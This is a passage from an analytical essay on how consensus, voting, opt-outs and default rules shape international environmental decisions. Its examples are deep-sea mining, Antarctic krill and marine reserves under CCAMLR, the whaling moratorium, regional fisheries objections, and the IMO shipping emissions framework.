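Supporters of a pause want to replace this uncertain default with a firm one. States began to form an alliance around the idea in 2022. The alliance could not make the Authority impose a moratorium, but Sian Owen of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition said it had the "authority of persuasion" in Mongabay's *A year before deep-sea mining could begin, calls for a moratorium build* (2022).

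The campaign grew after the deadline began to run. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) named 11 states that supported a pause or moratorium in December 2022. By the 2024 Assembly there were more than 30. Common Dreams counted 38 in July 2025, and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2026) gave the number as 40 in an open letter in March 2026. Campaigners counted 43 at the end of the Council's July session, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo then joined, bringing the total to 46, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

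Nauru's attempt to speed up mining may have helped its opponents to organise. The deadline gave them a date to campaign against and made the absence of rules, which had looked like ordinary delay, seem dangerous. But new research on deep-sea ecosystems and the American plan to license mining unilaterally also appeared in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the growth in opposition the deadline caused.

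Some of the 46 states would wait until scientists know more, while others want strong rules first. France has called for a pause of 10 to 15 years. According to PINA, the Authority's own Legal and Technical Commission gave the scientific argument for waiting some support in July 2026, when it pointed to large gaps in the data needed to set reliable environmental thresholds.

Forty-six states are too few to win a vote in the Assembly but more than enough to stop the code. France, Germany, Canada, Chile, Brazil, Spain and the United Kingdom have all called for a pause and sit on the Council in 2026, where any one of them could object. They still need a moratorium because blocking the code does not stop a company from applying without a code. But China, which wants a code, and other opponents of a moratorium can block one in much the same way, so the present arrangement continues although neither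 side likes it.

### Choosing the default

Negotiators can often choose what will happen if their successors fail to agree. The table shows five ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | Example | After a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction that expires | The rule that spread krill catches between areas, which lapsed in 2024 | The restriction ends |
| Permission that expires | Earlier limits for Indigenous whaling | The activity has to stop |
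| Automatic approval | A recommended mining plan that the Council does not reject in time | The activity goes ahead |
| Automatic restriction | The 50 percent cut in CFCs in the 1987 ozone treaty | The restriction takes effect |
| Ban with no expiry date | Commercial whaling, Antarctic minerals | The ban stays |

An expiry date on a restriction shifts the blocking power from the restriction's supporters to its opponents. In the five-state example, a permanent ban under unanimity can't fall below 8. If the ban expires and the default returns to 0, the states can agree on 2 at most. The 1982 whaling ban might well have ended in 1990 if its drafters had made that year an expiry date instead of a review date, because the whaling states would have needed only a little over a quarter of the votes to prevent renewal.

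Negotiators still use expiry dates because they make a restriction easier to accept. In October 2026 Greenland's parliament told the government to draft a law suspending seabed mining in Greenland's waters. One member of parliament, Juno Berthelsen, wanted the pause to end on 31 December 2029, with a possible two-year extension, according to UA.News' *Greenland Parliament approves drafting law for pause in seabed mining* (2026). All 17 members who voted supported the proposal, although the issue had previously divided them. A pause of 10 to 15 years on the international seabed might attract some states that would refuse a permanent ban. Its supporters would need to decide in advance what would happen when it expired.

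Permissions that expire create the opposite problem. The Whaling Commission allows some Indigenous communities to hunt whales for food, and renewing their catch limits used to require a three-quarters vote every few years. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked a renewal for communities in Alaska and Russia for several months. According to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*, the Commission used a new procedure for the first time in 2024 to extend the limits for six years from 2026. Under that procedure, the limits carry over if the hunt has not changed and scientists find that the limits will not harm the stock, so a minority can no longer threaten the hunt to win concessions on other issues.

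Automatic rules can work for precaution, as in the ozone treaty, or against it, as in the approval of mining plans.

However, choosing a default is itself a decision that someone can usually block. Five states that start from 0 and need unanimity will never adopt a ban. Restrictive defaults seem to be easiest to create while few states depend on the activity. By 1982 most members of the Whaling Commission no longer hunted whales commercially, and in 1991 nobody was mining in Antarctica. The Convention on the Law of the Sea banned unapproved seabed mining before anyone could mine the seabed at a profit. Krill fishing, by contrast, was already an established industry when the proposals for new protected areas came before the Antarctic commission.

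### When the default forbids too much

A restrictive default lets a minority forbid something that most states want and that may be useful. In the example, three of the five states prefer a strictness of 5 or less, but under unanimity they cannot get below 8. Letting one opponent keep a useful activity banned may be as unfair as letting one polluter keep a harmful activity legal.

A ban can harm poor countries. David Adeang, Nauru's president, told the Authority in 2024 that seabed minerals were "a necessity for our survival". Supporters of seabed mining also argue that the metals are needed for batteries and that mining them on land does more damage. If that is true, a ban moves the damage elsewhere and may not be the cautious choice.

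The usual reply is that wrongly forbidding a mine is easier to reverse than wrongly allowing one. States can open the mine later, but they may be unable to restore an ecosystem that mining has destroyed, and the nodules themselves take millions of years to form. Suppose mining would earn 10 units a year and might cause permanent damage worth 1,000. Waiting ten years for better research means giving up 100 units of earnings. If the research would show in time whether the damage will occur, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 10 percent.

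This argument assumes that research can settle the question and that members will lift the ban if the answer is reassuring. The whaling ban gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The Commission's scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to set a commercial limit. Many members now support the ban because they think killing whales is wrong, which is a respectable reason but a different one from the precautionary concern that whale stocks might not survive.

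Negotiators who want a ban to remain precautionary can make it easier to lift over time, or tie its end to a finding by independent experts. The Antarctic protocol makes its ban slightly easier to lift after 2048 by relaxing the rule for adopting changes, but all the 1991 states must still ratify a change, so most of the blocking power remains. Tying the end of a ban to expert findings would remove more of that power, but it would give states good reason to fight over who appoints the experts.

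## The record of consensus in Antarctic fisheries

Consensus allows one objector to delay a protective rule for years, but its defenders can argue that the delay is worthwhile because a rule everyone has accepted is likely to last. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) is a good test of this argument because its treaty commits it to conservation and it has held 45 annual meetings under the consensus rule.

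Governments signed the treaty in 1980, when Soviet krill fishing was growing quickly. The treaty defines conservation to include "rational use", which mainly means fishing. Members must keep fished stocks large enough to replenish themselves, protect the animals that feed on them, and avoid changes that could last more than two or three decades. *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) explains that members must also rely on the best available scientific evidence and take a precautionary approach when it is uncertain.

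The 27 members include the European Union. Ten other states have joined the treaty but take no part in decisions. A Scientific Committee, on which every member has a representative, advises on catch limits and reserves. It also works by consensus, and when it can't agree it passes on all the views, according to CCAMLR. A government can therefore block twice, because its scientists can dispute the advice and its diplomats can then cite the dispute as a reason to wait.

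### Early agreements

The 620,000-tonne krill limit dates from 1991 and covers the south-west Atlantic, where most of the fishing happens. It is a *trigger level*, at which fleets must stop fishing until the members have divided a much larger overall limit, now 5.61 million tonnes, among smaller areas. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) states that the trigger was the sum of the largest past catches in each part of the region and was not linked to an estimate of the stock. The cap therefore did not require any fleet to keep its catch below its past peak, and the total catch did not reach the cap until 2025.

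The next problem was illegal fishing for toothfish, a valuable deep-water species. By official estimates, unlicensed boats took more toothfish than licensed ones in the late 1990s. In 1999 the members adopted a scheme that documents each shipment from the vessel to the market, so that importing countries can refuse fish without papers. The illegal catch fell sharply over the following decade, although Australian and French patrols probably account for part of the decline.

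The Commission also moved early on bottom fishing, which can destroy corals and sponges. It restricted bottom trawling on the high seas in 2006, and a year later it began requiring members to assess the likely damage before their vessels used other bottom gear. De Augustinis (2022) reports that it closed eight more seabed sites to bottom fishing in 2022. Agreement on such sites has since become harder. Two members rejected another site in 2025, although the Commission had approved 11 on similar evidence, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025).

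Many fisheries bodies act only after a stock has collapsed, so these were real achievements. But members gave up little to adopt them. The krill cap was above what anyone was catching, the toothfish scheme protected licensed fleets from competitors, and few vessels trawled the Antarctic seabed. The early record shows that consensus can produce precautionary rules before a member has much to lose from them, but it is weaker evidence about rules that would reduce members' income.

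### How the members agreed on the Ross Sea

In 2009 the Commission created its first marine reserve, south of the South Orkney Islands, and promised a network of them by 2012. The Ross Sea, south of New Zealand, was one of the first large areas members considered. The United States and New Zealand each proposed a reserve there in 2012, then combined their plans into a single proposal for a reserve of about 2.3 million square kilometres.

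At a special meeting in July 2013, Russia questioned whether the Commission had the legal power to create marine reserves. Other objections that year concerned the size of the proposed areas, according to the Taipei Times (2014). The sponsors cut their proposal by about 40 percent, but China and Russia still blocked it in October 2014, along with a plan for East Antarctica.

The sponsors then offered more concessions, including a zone where vessels could catch krill for research, and China dropped its opposition in 2015. Russia agreed on 28 October 2016. The final reserve covers 1.55 million square kilometres and bans fishing in about 72 percent of that area. A separate research zone allows a limited toothfish catch. The region's total toothfish limit did not fall, so the reserve moved the fishing fleet without shrinking its catch. The members also limited the reserve to 35 years, less than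 its sponsors had wanted.

Russia's reasons for agreeing are less clear. The concessions on fishing made agreement easier, but most of them had already been offered when Russia refused in 2015. In 2016 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, raised the reserve directly with the Russian government. A Russian official was chairing the Commission, and Russia had declared 2017 a year of ecology. Any of these may have mattered. The deal supports the argument for patience, since it took four years and included both of the states that had objected, but the sponsors also relied on concessions and high-level diplomacy.

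### Ten years without another reserve

The members have not agreed on a new reserve since.

| Proposed reserve | First proposed | Main sponsors | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Sea | 2012 | United States, New Zealand | Adopted in 2016 |
| East Antarctica | 2012 | Australia, France, European Union | Blocked |
| Weddell Sea, first part | 2016 | European Union, Germany | Blocked |
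| Antarctic Peninsula | 2017 | Argentina, Chile | Blocked |
| Weddell Sea, second part | 2023 | Norway | Blocked |
| Cosmonauts Sea | 2026 | China | Discussed, not adopted |

The four blocked reserves and the existing ones would together cover about 26 percent of the Southern Ocean, according to The Ritz Herald's *ASOC Calls on CCAMLR to Adopt Antarctic Peninsula MPA*. Russia and China have been the main opponents throughout. In 2022 the United States put most of the blame on Russia and called its repeated rejection of the science "an abuse" of consensus, according to 1News' *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections* (2022).

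The two governments have given detailed reasons. At the 2025 meeting Russia said that the proposals contained no evidence that threats from fishing or climate change made reserves urgent. It wanted the East Antarctic reserve split into three, each with its own end date and monitoring plan. It also wanted the Commission to stop discussing new reserves until it had rewritten the rules for creating them. China said that those rules do not define a reserve, specify what data a sponsor must collect beforehand, or clearly require an end date.

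Most members replied that the present rules are adequate. They said the treaty's standard is the best evidence *available*, and that requiring "sufficient" evidence would reverse the precautionary approach by letting members delay protection whenever knowledge was incomplete. They also said a reserve can be justified without an identified threat, since one of its uses is to keep an undisturbed area for comparison.

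Each side accuses the other of a double standard. Belgium complained that some members demand more certainty for reserves than for fishing. China complained that many members are strict about krill catches but lenient about reserves. Russia added that members review fishing rules every year but settle a reserve once for a long period. That is a fair objection to reserves with no end date, but a weaker reason to suspend all talks, because members could add an end date to any proposal.

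One of the objections is circular. Critics say that nobody can judge the two existing reserves because the Commission has never approved a monitoring plan for either. But the Scientific Committee has endorsed the Ross Sea plan, and members are already carrying it out. Many members want the Commission to approve the plan, but it cannot because others withhold their consent.

Years of delay have done little to advance these proposals. The East Antarctic plan had 19 sponsors in 2025, after 12 years of revisions, but Russia and China were still unsatisfied. Since 2019, Argentina and Chile have reduced the protected zones they propose for the main krill area and drawn up a monitoring plan, also without success.

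### China's own proposal

In 2026 China proposed its own marine reserve. It would cover 127,000 square kilometres of what China calls the Cosmonauts Sea, off East Antarctica, according to *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (Walters, 2026). Krill fishing could continue there for part of every year, and the reserve would expire after 20 years unless all the members agreed to renew, amend or replace it. Critics say nobody catches krill in the parts that would be closed to krill fishing, according to Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026).

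The proposal came with a draft revision of the rules for all reserves. The draft would require years of systematic research before members could create a reserve. It would also delete two of the current aims for reserves: protecting features that local ecosystems depend on and preserving resilience to climate change. Daily Maverick compared the draft with the Commission's records and traced important parts to demands that Russia made in 2022 and 2023.

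Like China's proposed reserve, the Ross Sea reserve lapses unless it is renewed, as the law professor Karen Scott points out in UA.News' *China proposes 127,000 km² Antarctic reserve*, though it lasts 15 years longer. José María Figueres, who chairs the campaign group Antarctica2030, praised the proposal as a sign of Chinese leadership in an interview with a Chinese state newspaper (Shen (2026), in *Former Costa Rican president praises Chinese efforts in marine protection*). By sponsoring a reserve, China has at least accepted that the Commission should create more of them, which gives the other members something to bargain over. The draft rules are the greater danger to the older proposals, but they also need consensus, so the states that want large reserves can block them.

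The October 2026 meeting adopted none of this. The members agreed to keep negotiating on the Peninsula reserve and krill before their 2027 meeting, according to ABC Color's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026). Kerry and other supporters of the reserve said agreement was close. They may be right, but many delegates were also optimistic before the 2024 meeting, which went badly.

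### Krill: blocks on both sides

The trigger level limits how much krill the fleets can take but not where they take it. Penguins and seals with young to feed can't swim far for food, so a heavy catch close to a colony may harm them even if krill is plentiful elsewhere. In 2009 the members therefore divided the 620,000 tonnes among four sub-areas. They allowed at most 155,000 tonnes to be taken from the sub-area around the Antarctic Peninsula. The measure had an expiry date, so the members had to keep renewing it.

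By 2022 the Scientific Committee had a newer estimate of the sustainable catch for the Peninsula sub-area of 668,101 tonnes, more than four times the old share. China and Norway wanted larger catches. Argentina, Chile and many others were willing to allow them if the Commission created the Peninsula reserve at the same time. The members met in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2024 to work out how to combine larger catches with the reserve, according to CCAMLR (2025).

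Lynda Goldsworthy told Dialogue Earth, in *Fishing rows leave Antarctic protections dead in the water*, that the bargain collapsed in the last two days of that October's meeting. The members then failed to renew the measure that spread the catch. Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024) and Bloom and colleagues blame China and Russia. In the Commission's 2025 report, Australia and the United States blame "one Member" without naming it. China says in the same report that no delegation asked for the measure to lapse, that it expired because others insisted on tying krill to the reserve, and that going back to it is "definitely not a choice".

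In the 2024–25 season the fleets caught 4,917 tonnes more than the trigger level. They took about 58 percent of the total, some 362,000 tonnes, around the Peninsula, which was well over twice the old share. The fishery had to close on 1 August 2025, four months early, and closed early again on 12 August 2026, according to The New Indian Express's *Antarctic krill fishing* (2026).

The Scientific Committee advised in 2025 that the trigger level alone is not precautionary when the catch is so concentrated. China disagreed, saying that fleets naturally gather where krill is dense and that nobody had shown any harm. Tina Schoolmeester, who led the writing of a report on the fishery, told The New Indian Express that "the system is working", since fishing stops at the limit. She also thinks penguins may be among the animals most exposed to a concentrated catch. Both can be true, because the limit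 protects the krill stock as a whole but not any particular penguin colony.

In 2025 Norway tried to raise the limit to about 1.2 million tonnes (Walters 2026, *The krill crisis*). This time the supporters of the reserve blocked the increase. Chile said it would accept no increase without the full Peninsula reserve, and the European Union wanted monitoring and a spread of the catch first. Many members offered to restore the 2009 measure temporarily, but others refused. Australia told the meeting that consensus is "about moving together, not a right of veto". In the same statement it praised the Commission for refusing to raise the limit. A minority had wanted the increase, and the consensus rule had made it easy to refuse.

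The present arrangement therefore came from two uses of blocking power with opposite aims. As the default model would predict, the cap remained because it has no expiry date, while the rule spreading the catch across areas expired. For krill, the consensus rule has prevented a large increase in fishing, but it has also allowed a protection that nearly all members wanted to keep to lapse.

The bargain is also difficult to carry out in stages. If the members raise the limit first, China loses a reason to accept the reserve, and if they create the reserve first, its supporters can block the increase. The members could put both into a single measure with one expiry date, so that neither side could keep its half and refuse to renew the other. Supporters of the reserve would dislike the expiry date, since any member could then block the renewal.

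### Why agreement stopped

The consensus rule lets two members block the other 25, but it doesn't explain why agreement became rarer, because the rule was the same in 2009 and 2016. Voting would probably have produced more reserves, since most members call all four of the older proposals ready for adoption. It would also have shifted power in a way that some members would resent. Under the treaty, the European Union and its eight member states on the Commission can cast at most eight votes between them. With 26 votes in total, a three-quarters majority would be 20, so seven votes could block a decision. The Union and its member states could then block any decision by themselves, while China and Russia together could not.

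China and Russia also belong to the South Pacific's fisheries commission, whose members can decide by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails. If the two states accept closures there that they refuse in the Antarctic, the requirement for consensus probably explains much of the difference. The comparison would be rough, however, because the fisheries differ.

Geopolitics is another explanation. Delegates walked out when Russia spoke in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Ukraine reported that Russia had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist, on charges connected with his work for Ukraine's delegation. But Russia opposed reserves long before the invasion, and it accepted the Ross Sea reserve two years after annexing Crimea.

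Russia also blocks fishing by other countries, which is better evidence of a political motive. It has refused catch limits for toothfish around South Georgia, which Britain administers, and a research fishery off East Antarctica run by Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain. Fishnews, a Russian trade outlet, reports that Russia objects on technical grounds, such as the lack of standard fishing gear. Protecting wildlife is unlikely to be the reason, and Russia's own catch isn't at risk. If Russia dropped these objections after relations improved, without any new data, politics would be the likely cause.

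China's position on krill fits its fishing interests fairly well. Its fleet takes more than a third of the catch, and Goldsworthy says that China came to the 2024 meeting with expansion as its priority. Russia's position fits less well, because Russia catches little or no krill. Norway, China, South Korea and Chile took 97 percent of the 2025 catch, according to Domani's *In Antartide stop alla pesca intensiva di krill*. However, Russia's fisheries institute complains that reserves would close potential fishing grounds as well as traditional ones, so Russia may want to keep those areas open for a future fleet.

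Norway complicates this explanation because it shows that a large stake in the fishery does not determine a government's position. Norway's fleet took 52 percent of the catch, yet its government supports the Peninsula reserve. The country's leading krill company also supports it, although the reserve would close nearly 70 percent of the area where the company operates, according to Aker BioMarine's *CCAMLR 2025 a foundation built for Antarctic protection*. The company may see the reserve as something it must accept to get a higher catch limit, and it sells to customers who care about penguins.

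The Weddell Sea is a clearer test of motive, because other measures already close much of it to fishing. A state worried only about its present catch would lose almost nothing by accepting a reserve there. China and Russia have not accepted one, which suggests they are concerned about the precedent or about fishing that might become possible later.

The last explanation is that the members honestly disagree about the science. This is plausible for krill, since nobody has measured how much a concentrated catch harms penguins, and the Scientific Committee itself supports a higher limit in principle. It is less convincing for the reserves, where objections have continued despite repeated attempts to answer them. If a state's doubts are scientific, it should be able to say in advance what data would satisfy it, and to hold its own proposal to the same standard. China has now proposed a reserve,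 so the evidence it offers can be compared with the evidence it demands from others.

An outside assessment would help too, but in 2025 a single member blocked a performance review of the Commission that the European Union had offered to fund. The next opportunity is the ten-year review of the Ross Sea reserve, due in 2027. The Scientific Committee has endorsed a framework for it, with baseline data and indicators. If Russia and China accept the results, the other sponsors will learn what kind of evidence persuades them. If they dismiss the results because the Commission never approved a monitoring plan, it will be hard to believe that a lack of data was their main objection.

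## Whether outvoted states comply, opt out or leave

If the Antarctic commission could vote, a majority could close the waters off the Peninsula to fishing against the wishes of China and Russia. But the treaty lets a member opt out of a measure within 90 days, so China could do that and its trawlers could keep fishing there without breaking the treaty. Defenders of consensus expect outvoted states to behave like this, and much of their case depends on it.

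### When a vote enforces itself

The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli model the outvoted state's choice in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. The members of a body repeatedly decide whether to act together, for instance by closing a fishing ground. The action works only if every member takes part, and then gives each a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a member either a low amount *L*, less than *B*, or a high amount *H*, more than *B*. Members with low costs vote for the action, and those with high costs vote against it. Costs change between decisions, so members don't know in advance which side they will be on.

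If enough members vote in favour, all are supposed to take part. An outvoted member loses *H* − *B* by doing so. It can avoid that loss by refusing, but cooperation then ends for good. It therefore complies only if

*H* − *B* ≤ [*δ* / (1 − *δ*)] × *U*.

Here *U* is a member's average gain per decision under the voting rule. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. The fraction is the sum of the weights on all future decisions.

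In one example, three states decide by two votes out of three. The action brings each state a benefit of 1, and each state's cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. All three favour the action one time in eight, and each then gains 0.5. Exactly two favour it three times in eight. Those two then gain 0.5 each and the third loses 0.5, so the average gain is about 0.17. Over all decisions, *U* is 0.125. An outvoted state saves 0.5 by refusing, so it complies only if *δ* is at least 0.8. The table shows results for different values of the high cost.

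| High cost | Saved by refusing | Average future gain (*U*) | Lowest *δ* at which the loser complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1625 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.875 |

Under unanimity the states act only when all three want to, and *U* is 0.0625. But no state has to act against its own interest, so the rule needs no enforcement. With a high cost of 1.5, majority voting is worth twice as much as unanimity if *δ* is at least 0.8, and it breaks down if *δ* is lower.

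The model implies that majority rule suits bodies with stable governments, frequent decisions and members who usually agree. It also suits technical questions better than sensitive ones, so one body may sensibly use both rules. Paying outvoted members makes majority rule workable at somewhat lower values of *δ*, although members who favour a measure may then pretend to oppose it to be paid.

In the model, raising the voting threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters does not reduce what an outvoted state saves by refusing to comply. Only unanimity removes the incentive to refuse, which is a problem for reformers who want a high threshold. A higher threshold does leave fewer states outvoted, which matters when an action can succeed without every state.

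Another prediction, from Maggi and Morelli, is that bodies may move from unanimity to majority voting but never back. This fits the record badly, because the trade regime had stopped voting in practice by the 1960s and consensus rules have become more common among newer organisations.

The most important assumption is that every state wins some votes and loses others. Suppose one of the three states always has the high cost. It loses 0.5 whenever the other two agree, so it expects a net loss from staying in the body, and no value of *δ* will make it comply. Whaling states have been in roughly this position since 1982. Maggi and Morelli leave such lasting differences out of their main model, but they expect that the best rule would sometimes give a veto to the members with the least to lose from a breakdown.

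### Seven states that lost the whaling vote

Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against the commercial whaling ban in 1982. The 1946 whaling convention exempts a member from a new rule if it objects within 90 days. One objection gives the other members extra time to lodge their own, so that no member has to stop whaling while a competitor continues.

| State | Response to the ban | Commercial whaling since |
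|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Accepted it | Stopped |
| South Korea | Accepted it | Stopped |
| Peru | Objected, withdrew the objection in 1983 | Stopped |
| Soviet Union | Objected, never withdrew | Stopped in 1987 |
| Japan | Objected, later withdrew | Stopped in 1988, resumed after leaving in 2019 |
| Norway | Objected, never withdrew | Paused after 1987, resumed in 1993 |
| Iceland | Accepted it, left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation | Resumed in 2006 |

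Four of the seven gave up commercial whaling within about five years. The total catch also fell, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union killed 6,176 whales under their objections in 1986, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. In 2022, the commercial catch of Norway, Iceland and Japan was 999. Ageing fleets and weak demand for whale meat probably explain part of the fall.

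American pressure explains another part. If a country undermined the whaling rules, US law let the government cut its fishing quota in American waters by at least half and restrict its fish exports. Japan agreed in 1984 to withdraw its objection so that it could keep its quota. Norway suspended its commercial hunt, also under threat of sanctions, after killing 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987. But by the end of the 1980s American boats had taken over the fishing grounds, and Japan had no quota left to lose. When Norway resumed hunting in 1993, the United States protested but imposed no sanctions.

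Norway has gained only limited benefit from its legal exemption. Before the ban, its whalers killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Under the objection, they took 157 in 1993 and 736 in 2014. Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026) reports that they took 418 in 2026, out of a quota of 1,641. They have few buyers abroad because the convention on trade in endangered species bans international trade in whale products. Norway also has a reservation to that ban, but the Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, notes that it can trade legally only with countries that are also exempt, such as Iceland and Japan, or that never joined the convention.

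Iceland did not object in 1982, so it had no exemption. It obtained one 20 years later by leaving and then rejoining with a reservation. The reservation is still in dispute, according to the Animal Welfare Institute (2018). Other members' protests have not stopped the hunt, but Iceland cancelled its 2024 and 2025 hunts partly because demand was weak, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). It hunted again in 2026, but the government plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). If the bill passes, Iceland will have stopped for domestic reasons, more than 40 years after it lost the vote.

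Japan's exit had the most surprising result, because Japan killed fewer whales after leaving the Commission than before. After giving up its objection, Japan had kept hunting under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research, so Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then began a new programme. It killed 640 whales in 2018, including the Antarctic season that started that year. It killed 307 in 2020, its first full year outside the Commission, and 326 in 2025, adding up the figures for each species in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*.

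Leaving roughly halved Japan's catch. Outside the convention, Japan could no longer rely on research permits to justify hunting on the high seas, and it now hunts only in its own waters. It still sets catch limits by the method the Commission's scientists developed and sends them its data, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. But it added the larger fin whale to its commercial hunt in 2024, and no other government has a vote on its limits.

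Japan may not have lost its influence in the Commission either. Environmental groups believe African and Caribbean allies now represent its interests there, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. States from both regions co-sponsored the 2026 resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales (Alberts, 2026), though they may have had their own reasons.

The record partly supports the case for consensus, because the three most determined states all found a way around the vote. But if the Commission had needed consensus in 1982, any of the seven could have blocked the ban. Even with its exemptions, the ban seems to have protected far more whales than no decision would have.

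### Objections in regional fisheries bodies

Most regional fisheries bodies, which regulate fishing on the high seas, can vote on catch limits and let members opt out. A member usually has between about 50 days and six months to object, depending on the body. If one member objects, the others often get extra time to object too. In some bodies, a measure lapses for everyone if enough members object.

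Objections are uncommon in most of these bodies and tend to concern the division of a quota. In the north-west Atlantic, however, the European Community objected repeatedly between the mid-1980s and 1992 and set larger quotas for its own fleet. The dispute resumed in 1995, when the regional body gave the European Union 3,400 of the 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut available. The Union objected and set its own limit of 18,630 tonnes. That March, Canada seized a Spanish trawler in international waters.

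Under a settlement the following month, the European Union received more than its original quota and accepted observers on all its vessels in the area. The EU's objection and Canada's use of force had therefore both partly succeeded, but few states would want force to be the normal way to enforce a vote.

A large group of objectors can undo a vote for every member. In February 2023 the members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission voted to restrict floating devices that attract fish and ban their use for 72 days a year. The European Union and several coastal states objected. Once more than a third of the members had done so, the measure bound nobody. The following year the members agreed by consensus on rules without the 72-day ban.

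The South Pacific's fisheries commission has tried to make objections harder to abuse. A member has 60 days to object to a measure, and must:

- show that the measure discriminates unjustifiably against it or conflicts with the commission's treaty or other relevant international law;
- explain its reasons in detail;
- adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect.

A panel of three experts reviews the objection and has 45 days to report. If the panel rejects the objection, the member must apply the original measure or begin formal dispute proceedings.

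Russia was the first to use the procedure, in 2013, after the commission gave it no share of the jack mackerel catch. The panel agreed that this discriminated unjustifiably against Russia but found that Russia's own measure was not equivalent to the commission's. It recommended that Russia catch only what other fleets would leave unused of the total limit. In 2018 Ecuador objected to its small share of the same fishery, and the panel rejected the objection.

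These reviews are a good compromise between binding outvoted states and letting them leave. A state with a fair complaint can get relief without raising the total catch, and a state that only wants more fish has to defend its claim before outsiders. The high seas treaty allows states to opt out on similar grounds, but no panel automatically reviews their objections. Panels still cannot force a government to accept their findings, and two cases are too few to show how a major fishing power would react to losing an important one.

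### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, sets safety and pollution rules for ships. Parties to MARPOL, its main pollution treaty, can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote. The amendment then takes effect by *tacit acceptance*, under which a party accepts it unless it objects in writing before a deadline. A party that objects is exempt. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's shipping tonnage.

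The tonnage test gives a few small states considerable power, because shipowners register many of their vessels abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, so they would need only a little help to overturn an amendment.

In April 2025 members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would tighten limits on greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. Adoption in October looked likely, since 63 votes were ten more than two-thirds of those cast.

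The United States then campaigned against the plan. It threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), which also mentions growing reports of bullying. Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026) reports that the United States also threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions. According to Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, the United States aimed the threats especially at developing countries and those most exposed to climate change. Opponents also argued that the charge could raise shipping costs by more than 10 percent, according to Mishra (2025), in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved as nations fail to reach*.

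The day before the vote, President Trump wrote that the United States "will not adhere to it any way, shape, or form", according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*. On 17 October, members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Schuler and Ship & Bunker report that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote.

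Postponement needed only a simple majority, so the opponents did not have to show that they had enough votes to defeat the framework. They may have had enough. If all 57 states that voted for delay had voted against the framework, adoption would have needed 114 votes, and only 70 other states took part in the vote on delay. But some of the 57 probably wanted more time to negotiate and would have abstained or voted for the framework if forced to choose.

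The United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, according to Schuler. The framework could then have taken effect only after enough governments formally approved it. A government that did nothing would have helped the opponents, whereas under tacit acceptance it helps the majority.

The United States could have opted out of the framework if it had lost the vote. One likely reason it fought so hard to prevent adoption is that opting out would have done little for shipowners. Countries that apply a MARPOL rule can enforce it on foreign ships in their ports, so an American ship sailing to Rotterdam could have had to comply whatever its government had decided.

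The IMO did not adopt the framework in 2026. In May, members kept it as the basis for talks but agreed to keep discussing alternatives, according to WTOP News' *Nations preserve a plan to adopt a global fee on shipping emissions* (2026). They held five more days of talks in November but did not settle their differences. The IMO then used 4 December, the day it had reserved for adoption, to extend its ordinary committee meeting, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

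On that day the members put off adoption until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. They may instead choose a weaker plan, which they would first have to approve in April. Saudi Arabia has proposed letting shipowners invest directly in projects that cut emissions. Even if the original framework passes in October, it will not take effect until about February 2029, nearly two years later than first planned. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to the international courts.

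The case weakens one argument for voting, that it stops a powerful state from blocking a decision alone. The United States had one vote, but it could threaten many of the other voting governments. A secret ballot would make such threats harder to carry out, but citizens could no longer check how their government voted.

### What makes a loss acceptable

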